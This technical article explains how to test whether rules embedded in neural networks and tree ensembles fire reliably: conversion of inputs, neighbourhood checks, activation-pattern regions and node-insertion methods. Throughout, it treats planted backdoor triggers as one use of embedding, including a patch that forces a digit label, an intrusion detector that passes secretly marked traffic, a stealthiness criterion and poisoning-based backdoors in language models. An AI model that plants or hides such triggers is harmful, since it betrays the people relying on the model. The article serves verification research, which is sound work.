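# Verifying that knowledge embedded in a neural network activates under minimal input changes

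## What it means for a rule to be embedded and to fire

Knowledge embedding means making a machine-learning model obey a rule that a person has stated in advance, in addition to what the model learns from examples. A hospital might embed expert knowledge about a disease that its small set of patient records does not contain. An attacker might embed a rule that makes an intrusion detector let through any traffic carrying a secret mark. Both then need to know whether the rule determines the model's output on the inputs it covers.

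One natural test is to change ordinary inputs as little as possible so that the rule applies, then check whether the model gives the answer the rule prescribes. *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2020) formalised this test, with a required score of 100%, for tree ensembles, which are collections of decision trees that vote on a label. Neural networks are a harder case, and how much harder depends on what "reliably fires" means.

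### Classifiers and the rules they can obey

A classifier takes an input described by a list of numbers, its features, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images, the features are the brightnesses of 784 pixels and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network does the job in two steps. It computes a function f from m features to n scores, one score per label, and the label with the highest score becomes the answer:

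M(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x)

The function f is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until a loss, a measure of error on the training examples, is small. No single weight corresponds to a rule like "if these pixels are white, answer 8", so nobody can check for the rule by reading the weights.

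Huang and colleagues write a rule as a conjunction of feature ranges that implies a label:

(xᵢ ∈ [lᵢ, uᵢ] for every i in G) ⇒ y*

Here G is a subset of the features, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest permitted values of feature i, and y* is the label the model must output. The inputs that satisfy the rule's left-hand side form the premise region, R. R is a box that runs from lᵢ to uᵢ for each feature i in G and covers the full input range for every other feature. The rule fires on an input in R when the model outputs y*.

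This simple form covers two things that people usually study separately. The first is a planted trigger, a pattern that causes a fixed behaviour in a model. In Huang and colleagues' example, the trigger is a white patch near the bottom right of a digit image. Under the rule, the image should be labelled 8, whatever digit it shows, if the four pixels with coordinates (i, j), for i in {24, 25} and j in {25, 26}, all have brightness between 1 − ε and 1, where ε is a small number and 1 is white.

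The other is local robustness, which requires a model to give every input within a distance d of a given input x the same label as x. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, these inputs are those with every feature i in the range [xᵢ − d, xᵢ + d], and the required label is M(x), the model's label for x. This is the same kind of rule, with G containing all the features.

The two boxes have very different shapes, which matters for checking them. The patch rule fixes 4 pixels and leaves 780 free, so its premise region extends across the whole image space and contains every digit in every handwriting, along with a lot of visual noise. The robustness rule bounds all 784 pixels, so its region is a small neighbourhood of one image.

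*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) considers rules of a more general form, "for all x, P(x) → Q(f(x))", where the conclusion Q can be any logical condition on the scores. For instance, a rule may forbid an aircraft collision-avoidance network from advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dangerously near, but leave it free to choose among four turns. The premise P can also be more general than a box, since no box with constant bounds exactly describes a region where the permitted range of one feature depends on the value of another.

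### Three criteria, one of them without tolerance

M is the original model, M′ is the model after embedding, D is a set of ordinary test inputs, and c(x) is the converted input, which is x changed as little as possible to satisfy the premise. For the patch rule, conversion brightens whichever of the four pixels are too dark and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Huang and colleagues ask for the following.

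Preservation limits the damage to ordinary performance. The accuracy of M on D may exceed the accuracy of M′ on D by at most a chosen tolerance αₚ:

acc(M, D) − acc(M′, D) ≤ αₚ

Verifiability concerns the converted test set c(D), in which every test input has been through the conversion:

acc(M′, c(D)) = 1.0

In this second formula, the correct answer for a converted input is whatever the rule prescribes, so a handwritten 3 with a white patch counts as accurate when the model outputs 8. A third criterion, stealthiness, requires that M and M′ be hard to tell apart and is needed only for hostile embedding.

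Verifiability is the only one of these requirements that allows no exceptions. Preservation allows some slack through αₚ, and stealthiness is a matter of degree. A model that missed one converted image out of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set would score 0.9999 on verifiability and fail. It makes sense to be more lenient about preservation because it can conflict with the rule. An ordinary image of a 3 may happen to have white pixels in the corner that triggers the rule, so the correct answer on ordinary data would be 3 but the rule would require 8. Tolerating some errors on ordinary data makes it possible to require that the rule always hold.

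The absolute score is computed on a finite list of inputs. The criterion is formally the same for every list, but the lists vary a lot in length, so a perfect score can rest on very different amounts of evidence. In the datasets that Huang and colleagues use, a score of 1.0 means no failures on 38 converted inputs for Iris, a small dataset of flowers, and on 271,617 for an RNA dataset.

High accuracy on ordinary test data does not show that a model follows a rule. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026) measured both accuracy and rule compliance for models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a database of relations between things. On a dataset of family relations, a neural model called CompGCN ranked the right answers higher than UniKER, which combines a neural model with logical rules (mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is perfect, of 0.912 against 0.874). Yet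 CompGCN's predictions contradicted the hard rules, which allow no exceptions, 426 times per rule on average, against 62.5 for UniKER. These models differ from tree ensembles and image classifiers, but for those too, a test set in which the premise seldom holds contains little information about the rule.

### Four demands behind "the rule reliably fires"

Verifiability is one way to make the phrase precise. At least three others are in use, and people often quote results about one as if they were about another.

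Written with its quantifier, the verifiability criterion is

for all x in D: M′(c(x)) = y*

Anyone who can run the model can settle this by running it once per test input. The answer is exact but covers only those inputs.

A much stronger demand drops the test set and ranges over the premise region itself:

for all x in R: M′(x) = y*

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the standard way to check such a statement, which is to search for a counterexample, an x in R with M′(x) ≠ y*. One counterexample refutes the statement, and a proof that none exists establishes it. Testing alone can prove the statement only if R is small enough to test every input. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the 780 free pixels of the patch rule allow 256⁷⁸⁰ images, a number with 1,879 digits.

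Measurements show this gap between testing and proof. Flinkow and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST in the usual way and checked a version of local robustness in which no output score may move by more than 0.05 when every pixel may change by up to 0.3. For each test image they tried one random change and one found by an adversarial search, which follows the network's gradients towards the worst case. The network passed on 85.64% of the random changes and 0.49% of the adversarial ones. Training with a penalty for violations narrowed the gap but did not close it. A small network that steers a gliding drone, trained with such a penalty to respond smoothly to its sensors, satisfied the smoothness rule on 100% of random samples and 71.88% of adversarial ones. The search therefore found counterexamples near more than a quarter of the test inputs, and it may have missed others.

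The third demand replaces "for all" with a probability. Under a stated distribution 𝒫 of inputs,

Pr(M′(x) = y* | x in R) ≥ η, with x drawn from 𝒫

The left-hand side is the firing rate. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, study the general problem of deciding whether a ReLU network's output meets a specification with probability at least η. Some methods estimate this probability from random samples, at a stated confidence, while others compute bounds on it from the weights. Either way, the result applies only to the input distribution used. A 99% firing rate on patched handwritten digits is almost no evidence about the rate on patched noise, although both lie in the premise region.

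A rule that fires on all of R also meets the other two criteria, because the converted inputs lie in R and a rule with no counterexamples has a firing rate of 1 under every distribution. Neither of the other two implies that the rule fires on all of R. The verifiability criterion is a special case of the probabilistic demand, with η = 1 and a distribution that picks one of the converted test inputs at random.

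None of these three demands restrains the model outside R. A model that answers 8 to everything satisfies them all. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the same observation about language models: one that gives the attacker's chosen output to every prompt has a perfect success rate on triggers and has not implemented the trigger condition at all. Hence a fourth demand, selectivity, which in its strict form is

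for all x not in R: M′(x) = M(x)

The comparison with M ensures that when an ordinary 8 without a patch is classified as an 8, as it should be, this does not count as the rule firing. Kaneko avoids the difficulty by using a fixed string that would not be an ordinary answer, and allows some error in both directions. The model may fail to output the string on at most a share ε₁ of inputs that meet the condition, and may output it on at most a share ε₀ of those that do not, both under a fixed distribution. Some tolerance is hard to avoid for neural networks because their scores vary continuously, so if 8 scores clearly highest at the edge of the premise region, it also scores highest for inputs just outside it.

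A model that always outputs 8 fails preservation because its accuracy on ordinary digits would collapse. But preservation doesn't guarantee selectivity. Suppose the embedded rule also fires on patches with only two white pixels. Hardly any ordinary test image has such a corner, so accuracy on D would barely change, and the model would pass both preservation and verifiability with a broader rule than the one specified.

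### How rules get into networks

*Informed machine learning* means learning that combines data with prior knowledge, and *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) defines it formally. There are three main ways to embed a rule in a network. The first is to convert some inputs, give them the rule's label, and add them to the training data, which is also how an attacker poisons a dataset. The second is to impose constraints, either through a penalty in the loss for breaking the rule or through a final layer that changes a forbidden output to a permitted one. Pal and Li (2026), in *DisjunctiveNet*, build such a layer for if-then rules, and *Casper* (2026) aims to do so for constraints among several output variables. The third is to change the weights directly. In language models this is usually called knowledge editing, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026)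 describes the most common method, which is to find where the model stores a fact and then update those parameters.

Of the ways to embed a rule, adding training data gives the weakest guarantee. As *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) points out, gradient descent works on finitely many points, so even a training loss of zero does not guarantee a condition on an infinite set. A penalty in the loss has much the same weakness. A constraint layer can guarantee the rule by construction, and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes weight changes that enforce conditions on a whole region, such as "for every x between 0.5 and 1.5, the output lies between −0.8 and −0.4".

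When someone edits a fact in a language model, such as the location of Rome, the premise region is every way of asking where Rome is, and nobody can write that down as a list of ranges. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists the usual tests of such an edit: the new fact should hold across rephrasings and contexts, other facts should stay as they were, and the model's overall quality should not suffer. These tests correspond closely to firing, selectivity and preservation.

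### Why trees are easier to check than networks

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on single features. Each path from the top to a final label is a small rule that assigns that label to any input with the matching test results. A tree has as many paths as endpoints, so a computer can list them all. To check a rule over its entire premise region, the computer discards the paths that no input in the region can take and examines the labels on the rest.

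Huang and colleagues give an example with the Iris data. Their rule is that a sepal width of 2.5 and a petal width of 0.7 imply the species *versicolor*. Before any embedding, the tree has eight paths, and checking them covers all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy the premise. Five paths require a petal width above a threshold of at least 1.55, so none of these inputs can take them. The other three end in *versicolor*, *setosa* and *virginica*, so the rule fails. For example, the tree classifies any flower with those two widths and a petal length of 2 as *setosa*.

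A ReLU network also divides its input space into pieces. On each piece, a fixed set of neurons is active (has positive output), and the scores are linear functions of the features. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and six neurons, in which only seven of the 64 conceivable on-off patterns occur. One of them covers the inputs with x > 0 and y > x, where the network outputs −x.

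If we could list the pieces, checking a rule would be about as mechanical as it is for a tree. The score difference is linear inside each piece, so its extreme values occur at corners. Assuming a bounded input space, we would only need to test the corners of each piece's overlap with the premise region. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, while the number of paths in a tree grows only in proportion to its size. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard.

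Checking a rule is hard in the worst case. Local robustness is a rule of exactly the form above, and verifying it for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note. The earlier results don't show this by themselves, because a verifier doesn't have to count pieces. A small network or a small premise region may still be manageable.

A tree ensemble can also have too many combinations of paths to check individually. An input takes one path in every tree, so a forest of 100 trees with eight paths each has up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. But the forest decides by majority vote, so if more than half of the trees each give the rule's label throughout the premise region, the forest does too, and those trees can be checked one at a time. The neurons of a network do not vote on the label separately, so there is no comparable way to split the check into small independent ones.

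## How the changed inputs are chosen

How much a perfect score on converted inputs shows depends on which inputs the conversion produces. Changing an input "as little as possible" is an incomplete instruction, because researchers use the idea of a minimal change for three different calculations, and Huang and colleagues mean only one of them.

### Three problems with similar names

Let ‖x′ − x‖ be the size of the change from x to x′, however we choose to measure it. **Conversion** starts from any input x and finds the nearest input that satisfies the premise:

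c(x) = argmin ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ in R

The model does not appear in this formula. Anyone who knows the rule can convert an input without running the network.

A **neighbourhood check** starts from an input x in R on which the rule already fires, and tests whether it still fires after every change up to a chosen radius ε. Let g(x′) be the lead of the rule's label, meaning the score of y* minus the highest other score. The problem is then to

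minimise g(x′), over all x′ in R with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

If the smallest lead is positive, the rule fires throughout the neighbourhood.

The **nearest failure** is the least change that stops the rule from firing while its premise still holds:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ in R with M(x′) ≠ y*

*DeepSafe* (2017), an early method for checking robustness, defines adversarial perturbations as minimal changes to correctly classified inputs that make the network misclassify them. Most work on adversarial examples uses "minimal change" in a similar sense.

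Checking a neighbourhood and finding the nearest failure are two ways of approaching the same problem. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes the connection for local robustness, where verifying a radius means proving that the smallest label-changing perturbation is larger than that radius. Conversion has no such connection to the model's behaviour, so an input may need only a tiny change to satisfy the premise and still end up where the rule fails.

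### Moving each feature to its nearest bound

When the premise is a list of feature ranges, conversion takes one pass over the features. A value below its range moves up to lᵢ, a value above its range moves down to uᵢ, and all other values stay the same. Huang and colleagues define their converted inputs this way. No input in R changes any single feature by less, so none has a smaller total change under the usual measures.

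Suppose a flower has a sepal width of 3.1 cm and a petal width of 1.8 cm. To satisfy the Iris rule that requires 2.5 cm and 0.7 cm, conversion reduces the sepal width by 0.6 cm and the petal width by 1.1 cm. The distance between the original and converted flowers depends on the norm, the formula that combines the changes in individual features into one number. The table compares this conversion with two changes to an MNIST image: turning four black pixels white, and shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.05.

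| Norm | What it measures | Flower | Four-pixel patch | Faint change everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 4 | 784 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 1.7 | 4 | 39.2 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 1.25 | 2 | 1.4 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 1.1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Which image has changed more depends on the norm. The patch covers few pixels, so it is a tiny change under L0, but it is the largest possible change under L∞ because it shifts at least one pixel across the full brightness range, from 0 to 1. Patched digits therefore usually lie far outside the small L∞ neighbourhoods that verifiers check around ordinary digits, and a network with a planted patch rule can still be provably robust in all of those neighbourhoods.

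Now suppose the rule allows a sepal width in [2.4, 2.6] and a petal width in [0.6, 0.8]. The same flower moves to the corner (2.6, 0.8), with changes of 0.5 and 1.0. The distance moved is 1.5 in L1, about 1.12 in L2 and 1.0 in L∞.

Under L1 and L2 this is the only nearest point. Under L∞ there are many, because the distance is the largest change in any one feature. The petal width has to fall by 1.0, so every other feature can move by up to 1.0 without increasing the distance. The sepal width could end anywhere from 2.4 to 2.6. The petal length could change too, although it isn't in the rule.

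This freedom can change the result of a test. Before any embedding, the Iris tree from the previous section labels the converted flower *versicolor* if the petal length stays at its original 4.8, and *virginica* if it increases to 5.0. Both conversions are minimal in L∞, but the rule fires on only one of them. Moving only the violating features, each to its nearest bound, removes the ambiguity.

When a premise only restricts individual features to ranges, the choice of norm doesn't matter, because the same point is nearest under L1, L2 and L∞. When a premise links features, the nearest point can depend on the norm. For the premise x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 and the input (0, 0), the nearest point is (0, 2) in L1, (0.8, 1.6) in L2 and (4/3, 4/3) in L∞. For a premise like this, a report of "100% on converted inputs" is incomplete unless it names the norm.

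### Converted inputs land on the edge

A feature that starts outside its range ends exactly on a bound, so every test input from outside R lands on the edge of R. This holds for premise regions of any shape, because if the nearest point were in the interior, moving it slightly towards x would give a nearer one. Only test inputs that already satisfied the premise can be in the interior, and many rules have few or no such inputs.

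A one-feature example shows how badly this can go. Let

f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.1

and let the rule be "x in [0, 1] implies f(x) > 0". A network with two ReLU neurons can compute this function, because |x − 0.5| equals ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x). Test inputs below 0 convert to 0 and test inputs above 1 convert to 1. At both points f is 0.4, so the rule fires. A million such test inputs would give a perfect score while trying only two distinct points. Yet the rule fails for every x between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a fifth of the premise region.

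A neighbourhood check around the converted input 0 finds the problem only if its radius is at least 0.4, since the nearest failure is at x = 0.4. Random values from the whole range would work better here, because twenty independent uniform draws from [0, 1] would all miss the failing interval only about 1% of the time. However, inputs converted to random values are no longer minimally changed.

The blind spot matters more when the ranges are wider. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues generated rules by picking some features at random and giving each a single random value between its minimum and maximum in the training data. Such a premise permits only one value for each feature it constrains, so there are no other permitted values to test. The patch rule is close to this case. Conversion sets a dark pixel to 1 − ε, the faintest white the rule permits, and never tries pure white, but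 the difference is slight when ε is small.

Expert rules often have wide ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest for programs that prove properties of networks. One set of problems, from the aerospace company Collins, concerns networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. It includes rules that if the sensor readings lie in given ranges, the prediction must stay within an expected range. For the wider rules, converted inputs would test the boundary of the sensor ranges, and most combinations inside it would be tested only by chance.

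### How large a neighbourhood?

A neighbourhood check reaches the interior, but it requires choosing the neighbourhood's size, ε, and the right value is seldom obvious. If ε is too small, the check covers almost nothing beyond the starting input, and if it is too large, the neighbourhood includes inputs that should get a different label.

For images, there may be no radius large enough to reach test images but small enough to exclude misclassified ones. Geng, Le and colleagues show a test image of the digit 1 whose closest training image is 0.53 away in L∞. The network misclassifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. Any neighbourhood of the training image that reached the test image would also contain the misclassified one, so no proof could show that the network classifies the whole neighbourhood correctly. Geng, Le and colleagues also found that,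 for every digit, even the two closest MNIST images of that digit were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition.

The radius often reflects what verifiers can handle. VNN-COMP 2026 uses a radius of 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, for its vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a basic method could already verify. This is sensible for comparing verifiers, but the share of remaining cases that a verifier proves does not estimate how often the property holds on ordinary images.

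The Collins problems change 2 to 16 of the sensor inputs by 5% to 40%, and these radii are easier to relate to the application. An engineer can at least compare a 5% change with a sensor's known error, but has no such comparison for a change of 0.05 in every pixel.

### Changes that could not happen

Changing features one at a time ignores the relations between them. If the converted flower has a petal width of 0.7 and keeps its petal length of 4.8, its petal is almost seven times as long as it is wide. The width of 0.7 also falls in a gap between species, since no flower in the Iris data has a petal width strictly between 0.6 and 1.0. The randomly generated rules ignore relations between features too, because values chosen separately for each feature can form combinations that never occur.

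*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* treats this as a general difficulty. The 2025 paper calls the distribution of inputs that a network will actually meet the "data manifold", and considers it crucial to most attempts to specify correct behaviour. One could add it to the conversion problem by requiring x′ to be plausible as well as in R:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ in R with p(x′) ≥ τ

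Here p is an estimate of how likely an input is, and τ is a threshold. The difficulty is then in estimating p, which has to be done from data and is least reliable where data are scarce. Even specialists sometimes do without such an estimate. In the competition's power-grid problems, the network receives changed electricity loads, and Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers acknowledge the change "does not exactly match physical laws".

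Whether unrealistic inputs matter depends on the purpose of the rule. Someone who plants a trigger may want a pattern that never occurs by chance, in which case the rule is meant to cover unnatural converted inputs. If the rule encodes expert knowledge about flowers, success on a flower that could not exist is weak evidence about real flowers, and failure harms nobody.

The change can also be described by its physical cause. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026), Duong, Le and colleagues put a small network in front of the one they want to check. The added network takes only a strength z between 0 and 1 as input, and outputs the original recording or image after a filter, blur or time-warp of that strength. The verifier then checks whether the label stays the same for every z in the chosen range.

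In one example, time-warping at full strength changes the four values (1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0) to (1.2, 0.7, 3.4, 2.8). At lower strengths, all four values move together along the line between these two points. A box that contains this line also contains (1.2, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0), where only the first value has changed, but this warp cannot produce that point at any strength.

Duong and colleagues measured the effect of those extra points on 3,564 problems with filters and motion blur, across images, spoken commands and heart recordings. When they drew boxes around the possible changes, the verifier proved none of the properties and reported 3,546 counterexamples, which they class as spurious because they break the constraints of the filter or blur. When they used the strength parameter instead, the verifier proved 2,582 properties, found valid counterexamples to 760, and ran out of time on 222. Duong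 and colleagues concede that tighter boxes might have done better. Time-warping was harder, and the verifier proved 947 of 1,944 properties and settled none of the others.

A physical description of the changes can also be too narrow. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) examines blur and independent pixel noise together, since real images can have both. In tests at different blur angles, its supplement reports 156 to 185 proofs of safety for blur in fixed patterns, but only 53 to 126 for blur and noise combined. Evidently, some networks pass a check for blur alone because it leaves out the noise.

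The description of the physical cause may itself be approximate. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, represents the blur of a 5 × 5 patch of pixels with four numbers: two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. It trains a network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur formula, then verifies the detector and this network together. Strictly speaking, a proof covers only the imitated blur, though the paper judges the imitation error negligible next to the sensor's own noise. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) needs no such imitation for camera movement, because it derives an exact formula that gives the pixel values from the camera's position.

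### Small edits to text

For text, the natural counterpart of a norm is edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It is easy to compute but a poor guide to meaning. Suppose a rule applies to sentences that contain the word "not", and the input is "The valve is now open". The nearest sentence that satisfies the premise is "The valve is not open", which differs by one letter but means the opposite. By contrast, "Someone has opened the valve" is many edits away but means nearly the same as the input.

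If the premise is that the text contains a planted trigger, such as a fixed string of nonsense characters, researchers can insert the string and the rest of the text keeps its meaning. When the premise is about meaning, as with the edited fact about Rome, there is no bound to move the input to, so researchers have to write or generate rewordings and judge whether the premise holds.

One way to recover ranges is to first turn each sentence into a list of numbers, as a set of competition problems called safeNLP does with 30 numbers per sentence. A verifier can then check a box around a sentence as it would for an image. But most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence, and a good paraphrase may well lie outside it. Geng, Le and colleagues raise the same doubt about similarity in general, noting that it is unclear whether an image and a cropped copy of it should count as similar,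 or two sentences that differ by a synonym.

### Regions defined by hidden neurons

If distances between inputs are a poor guide, one could look for similarity inside the network instead. *DeepSafe* already used data to search for safe regions, rather than checking only around a few individual inputs. Geng, Le and colleagues go further and define the region by what the hidden neurons do.

The method takes all training images of one digit and records which hidden neurons are active for each image. A neuron is included in the digit's activation pattern if it is in the same state, active or inactive, for at least a share δ of the images. The pattern leaves all other neurons free. The new premise region consists of every input that puts the included neurons into those states, however far apart the inputs are in pixel space. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives all of these inputs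 the right label.

Lowering δ shrinks the region a pattern covers, which can exclude misclassified inputs but also leaves out more test images. With δ = 1, a pattern contains only neurons that are in the same state for all the training images, so its region is broad. For the digit 1, the region included 1,124 of the 1,135 test images, but also inputs that the network misclassified. With δ = 0.99, the pattern contains more neurons and the region includes 959 test images, or 84%. The verifier proved that the network labels every input in this region as 1. With δ = 0.90, the region includes only 126 test images.

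By comparison, neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. The 84% is the highest figure among the ten digits. Patterns built with the same δ covered 71% to 82% of the test images for the other nine. The reported proof for a whole region concerns only the digit 1, and the network was small, with four layers of 256 neurons.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how many of the listed neurons are necessary for a proof. Their simplest algorithm frees one neuron at a time and reruns the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free; otherwise it goes back into the pattern. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage from 71.5% to 98.8% of the test images. It took 751 verifier runs. A variant that frees random groups of neurons took 33 runs and reached 93.0% coverage.

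A pattern is "minimal" here if freeing any other neuron would make the proof fail; the word doesn't refer to the size of a change to an input. Several different patterns can be minimal, so the result may depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the neurons. The algorithm also keeps any neuron for which the verifier runs out of time, even if the proof doesn't need it. The gain in coverage is still large, including for the other digits shown. Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable, because for the digit 1 the later paper reports 70% coverage for its starting pattern, not 84%, with the same δ and the same type of network.

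These regions contain far more of the data than small neighbourhoods do, but they are hard for a person to interpret. Anyone can check on an image whether "pixel (24, 25) is white", but not whether it matches a list of 480 neuron states. Geng, Wang and colleagues leave translating such lists into human-readable form to future work. Besides good images, the regions can also contain what the earlier paper calls "garbage" images, which don't look like any digit.

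The method is also somewhat circular, because the proof's premise comes from the network being tested. If training taught the network to treat some sevens as ones, the pattern may include those sevens, and the proof would still succeed. Retraining changes what each neuron does, so the old pattern no longer describes the same inputs. For an embedded rule, someone could extract a pattern from patched digits and prove that every input with this pattern gets the label 8. The proof would not cover any patched digit that activates the neurons differently, and nobody could spot such a digit by looking at it.

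## Guaranteed firing in decision-tree ensembles

Testing converted inputs leaves most of the premise region unchecked, but in a decision tree a program can cover the whole region by checking paths. Huang and colleagues used these path checks to meet the verifiability criterion, and the design of one of their two methods guarantees a perfect score. The result is also useful in practice because tree ensembles are practitioners' preferred choice for tabular data, according to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025).

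### Why relabelling paths is enough

Given a rule, Huang and colleagues sort a tree's paths into three classes:

- paths that test none of the rule's features;
- paths that test at least one of them and are consistent with the premise, so that some input can pass all the tests and also satisfy the premise;
- paths that conflict with the premise, so that no input in the premise region can take them.

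Every input in the premise region must therefore take a path without a conflict, called a compatible path. If all compatible paths end in the rule's label, the rule fires throughout the premise region. This argument needs no test data or distances, and it covers unrealistic inputs as well as realistic ones. For a single tree the condition is also necessary, because each compatible path has at least one input in the premise region that follows it.

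The Iris tree has three paths compatible with the rule that a sepal width of 2.5 and a petal width of 0.7 imply *versicolor*. The *setosa* path tests only petal length, which isn't in the rule, while the *versicolor* and *virginica* paths also test petal width. To embed the rule, an algorithm has to deal with the *setosa* and *virginica* paths, which Huang and colleagues call "unlearned".

### Retraining on converted inputs

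The simpler algorithm changes only the training data. For each unlearned path, it picks a random training example that takes the path, converts it, gives it the rule's label and adds it to the data. It then retrains the tree and lists the unlearned paths again. It stops when none are left or after a maximum number of rounds.

On Iris, this produces a tree that first labels flowers with a petal width of at most 0.65 as *setosa*, whereas the original tree first tested petal length. The new tree also splits the old *virginica* path at a petal width of 1.05 and labels the lower part *versicolor*. A flower with a petal width of 0.7 now gets the label *versicolor* whatever its other measurements, so the rule fires on its whole premise region.

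However, the retrained tree follows a broader rule than intended. It labels a flower *versicolor* whenever its petal width is above 0.65 and at most 1.05, even if its sepal width is far from 2.5. The training data can't correct this, because most of that range falls in the gap between species.

Retraining may fail. A small change in the data can reshape a tree, so fixing one path may create unlearned paths elsewhere, and the algorithm may run out of rounds. But if the algorithm stops with no unlearned paths in a tree, the list of paths proves that the rule fires in that tree.

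### Inserting nodes into a tree

The other algorithm edits the tree directly. Suppose a rule requires feature f to lie within ε of a value b. The algorithm selects a node on an unlearned path and inserts two tests above it, which compare f with b − ε and b + ε. If f is between them, the input goes to a new leaf with the rule's label. Otherwise, it continues to the original node and gets the same label as before.

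For instance, the algorithm could insert tests on petal width just before the *setosa* endpoint. A flower with a petal length of 2 would then be classified as *versicolor* if its petal width was within ε of 0.7, and as *setosa* otherwise. After the same edit on the *virginica* path, every path compatible with a petal width of 0.7 ends in *versicolor*.

To choose where to insert the tests, the algorithm climbs from the end of an unlearned path towards the root. It continues while all paths through the current node are unlearned and the branches below leave at least one of the rule's features untested. It then randomly picks one of the nodes it passed.

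An insertion high in the tree can fix many paths at once. A single MNIST tree had 3,130 unlearned paths on average. The algorithm fixed them with 3.6 insertions, while retraining needed 3,393 extra examples. Each unlearned path gets at most one insertion, so embedding a rule adds at most two levels to the tree's depth.

Each insertion tests only one of the rule's features, even when the premise has several. The guarantee still holds, because an input that satisfies the whole premise satisfies each part of it. But the tree can also apply the rule to inputs that satisfy only the tested part. If the algorithm had inserted a test on sepal width before the *setosa* endpoint, every flower that reached that test with a sepal width of 2.5 would have been classified as *versicolor*.

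### Changing a majority of the trees

A forest decides by majority vote, so modifying ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 of its n trees is enough, or 101 trees in a forest of 200. Each modified tree may contain only part of the rule, such as the range for one feature. An input in the full premise region satisfies every part, so all the modified trees vote for the rule's label.

Spreading the rule over many trees also makes the forest more selective than a single tree. If a flower matches the rule only on sepal width, only the trees that test sepal width give it extra votes for *versicolor*.

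Preservation has no similar guarantee. Huang and colleagues argue that an ordinary input is unlikely to be misclassified, because it would have to take one of the rule's compatible paths in all the modified trees at once. But if the original vote is close, changes in a few trees are enough to reverse it. The loss of accuracy depends on the data and the vote margins, so it has to be measured.

The majority argument also depends on the trees having equal votes. Boosted ensembles add up the trees' scores, so a few trees with large scores can outweigh many others. Huang and colleagues expect their method to extend to boosted ensembles, but their experiments focus on random forests, in which the trees vote. For forests that predict a number by averaging the trees' outputs, they note that every tree has to change.

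### Results with one rule

The experiments used six datasets, with 20 randomly generated rules for each. The firing rates below are shares of converted test inputs.

| Dataset | Trees | Firing rate before | After retraining | After insertion | Retraining time (s) | Insertion time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 0.364 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
| Breast Cancer | 200 | 0.475 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.522 | 0.558 |
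| Cod-RNA | 100 | 0.305 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 383 | 49 |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.096 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 15,261 | 1,831 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 0.092 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1,001 | 173 |
| Microsoft malware | 300 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1,289 | 489 |

Before embedding, the rates for MNIST and Sensorless were close to chance, as expected for random rules with 10 and 11 possible labels. After embedding, both methods reached 1.000 on every dataset. Node insertion guarantees this result if the program is correct, but the retraining algorithm's success on these rules is an empirical finding.

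Average accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.001 in the forests. Single trees were less stable, and their average accuracy on Iris fell from 0.956 to 0.948 after retraining. When Huang and colleagues compared 500 random single trees with 500 random forests per dataset, accuracy changes varied much less among the forests.

### Several rules, and pruning

Retraining became less reliable as forests had to learn more rules. On Sensorless, the firing rate fell to 0.985 with three rules, 0.922 with five and 0.889 with nine, though on the malware data it was still 0.998 with nine. Node insertion kept the firing rate at 1.000 in every case, but it can add two levels of depth per rule. Its speed advantage also shrank, and with nine rules on Sensorless it took 16,583 seconds, compared with 21,024 for retraining.

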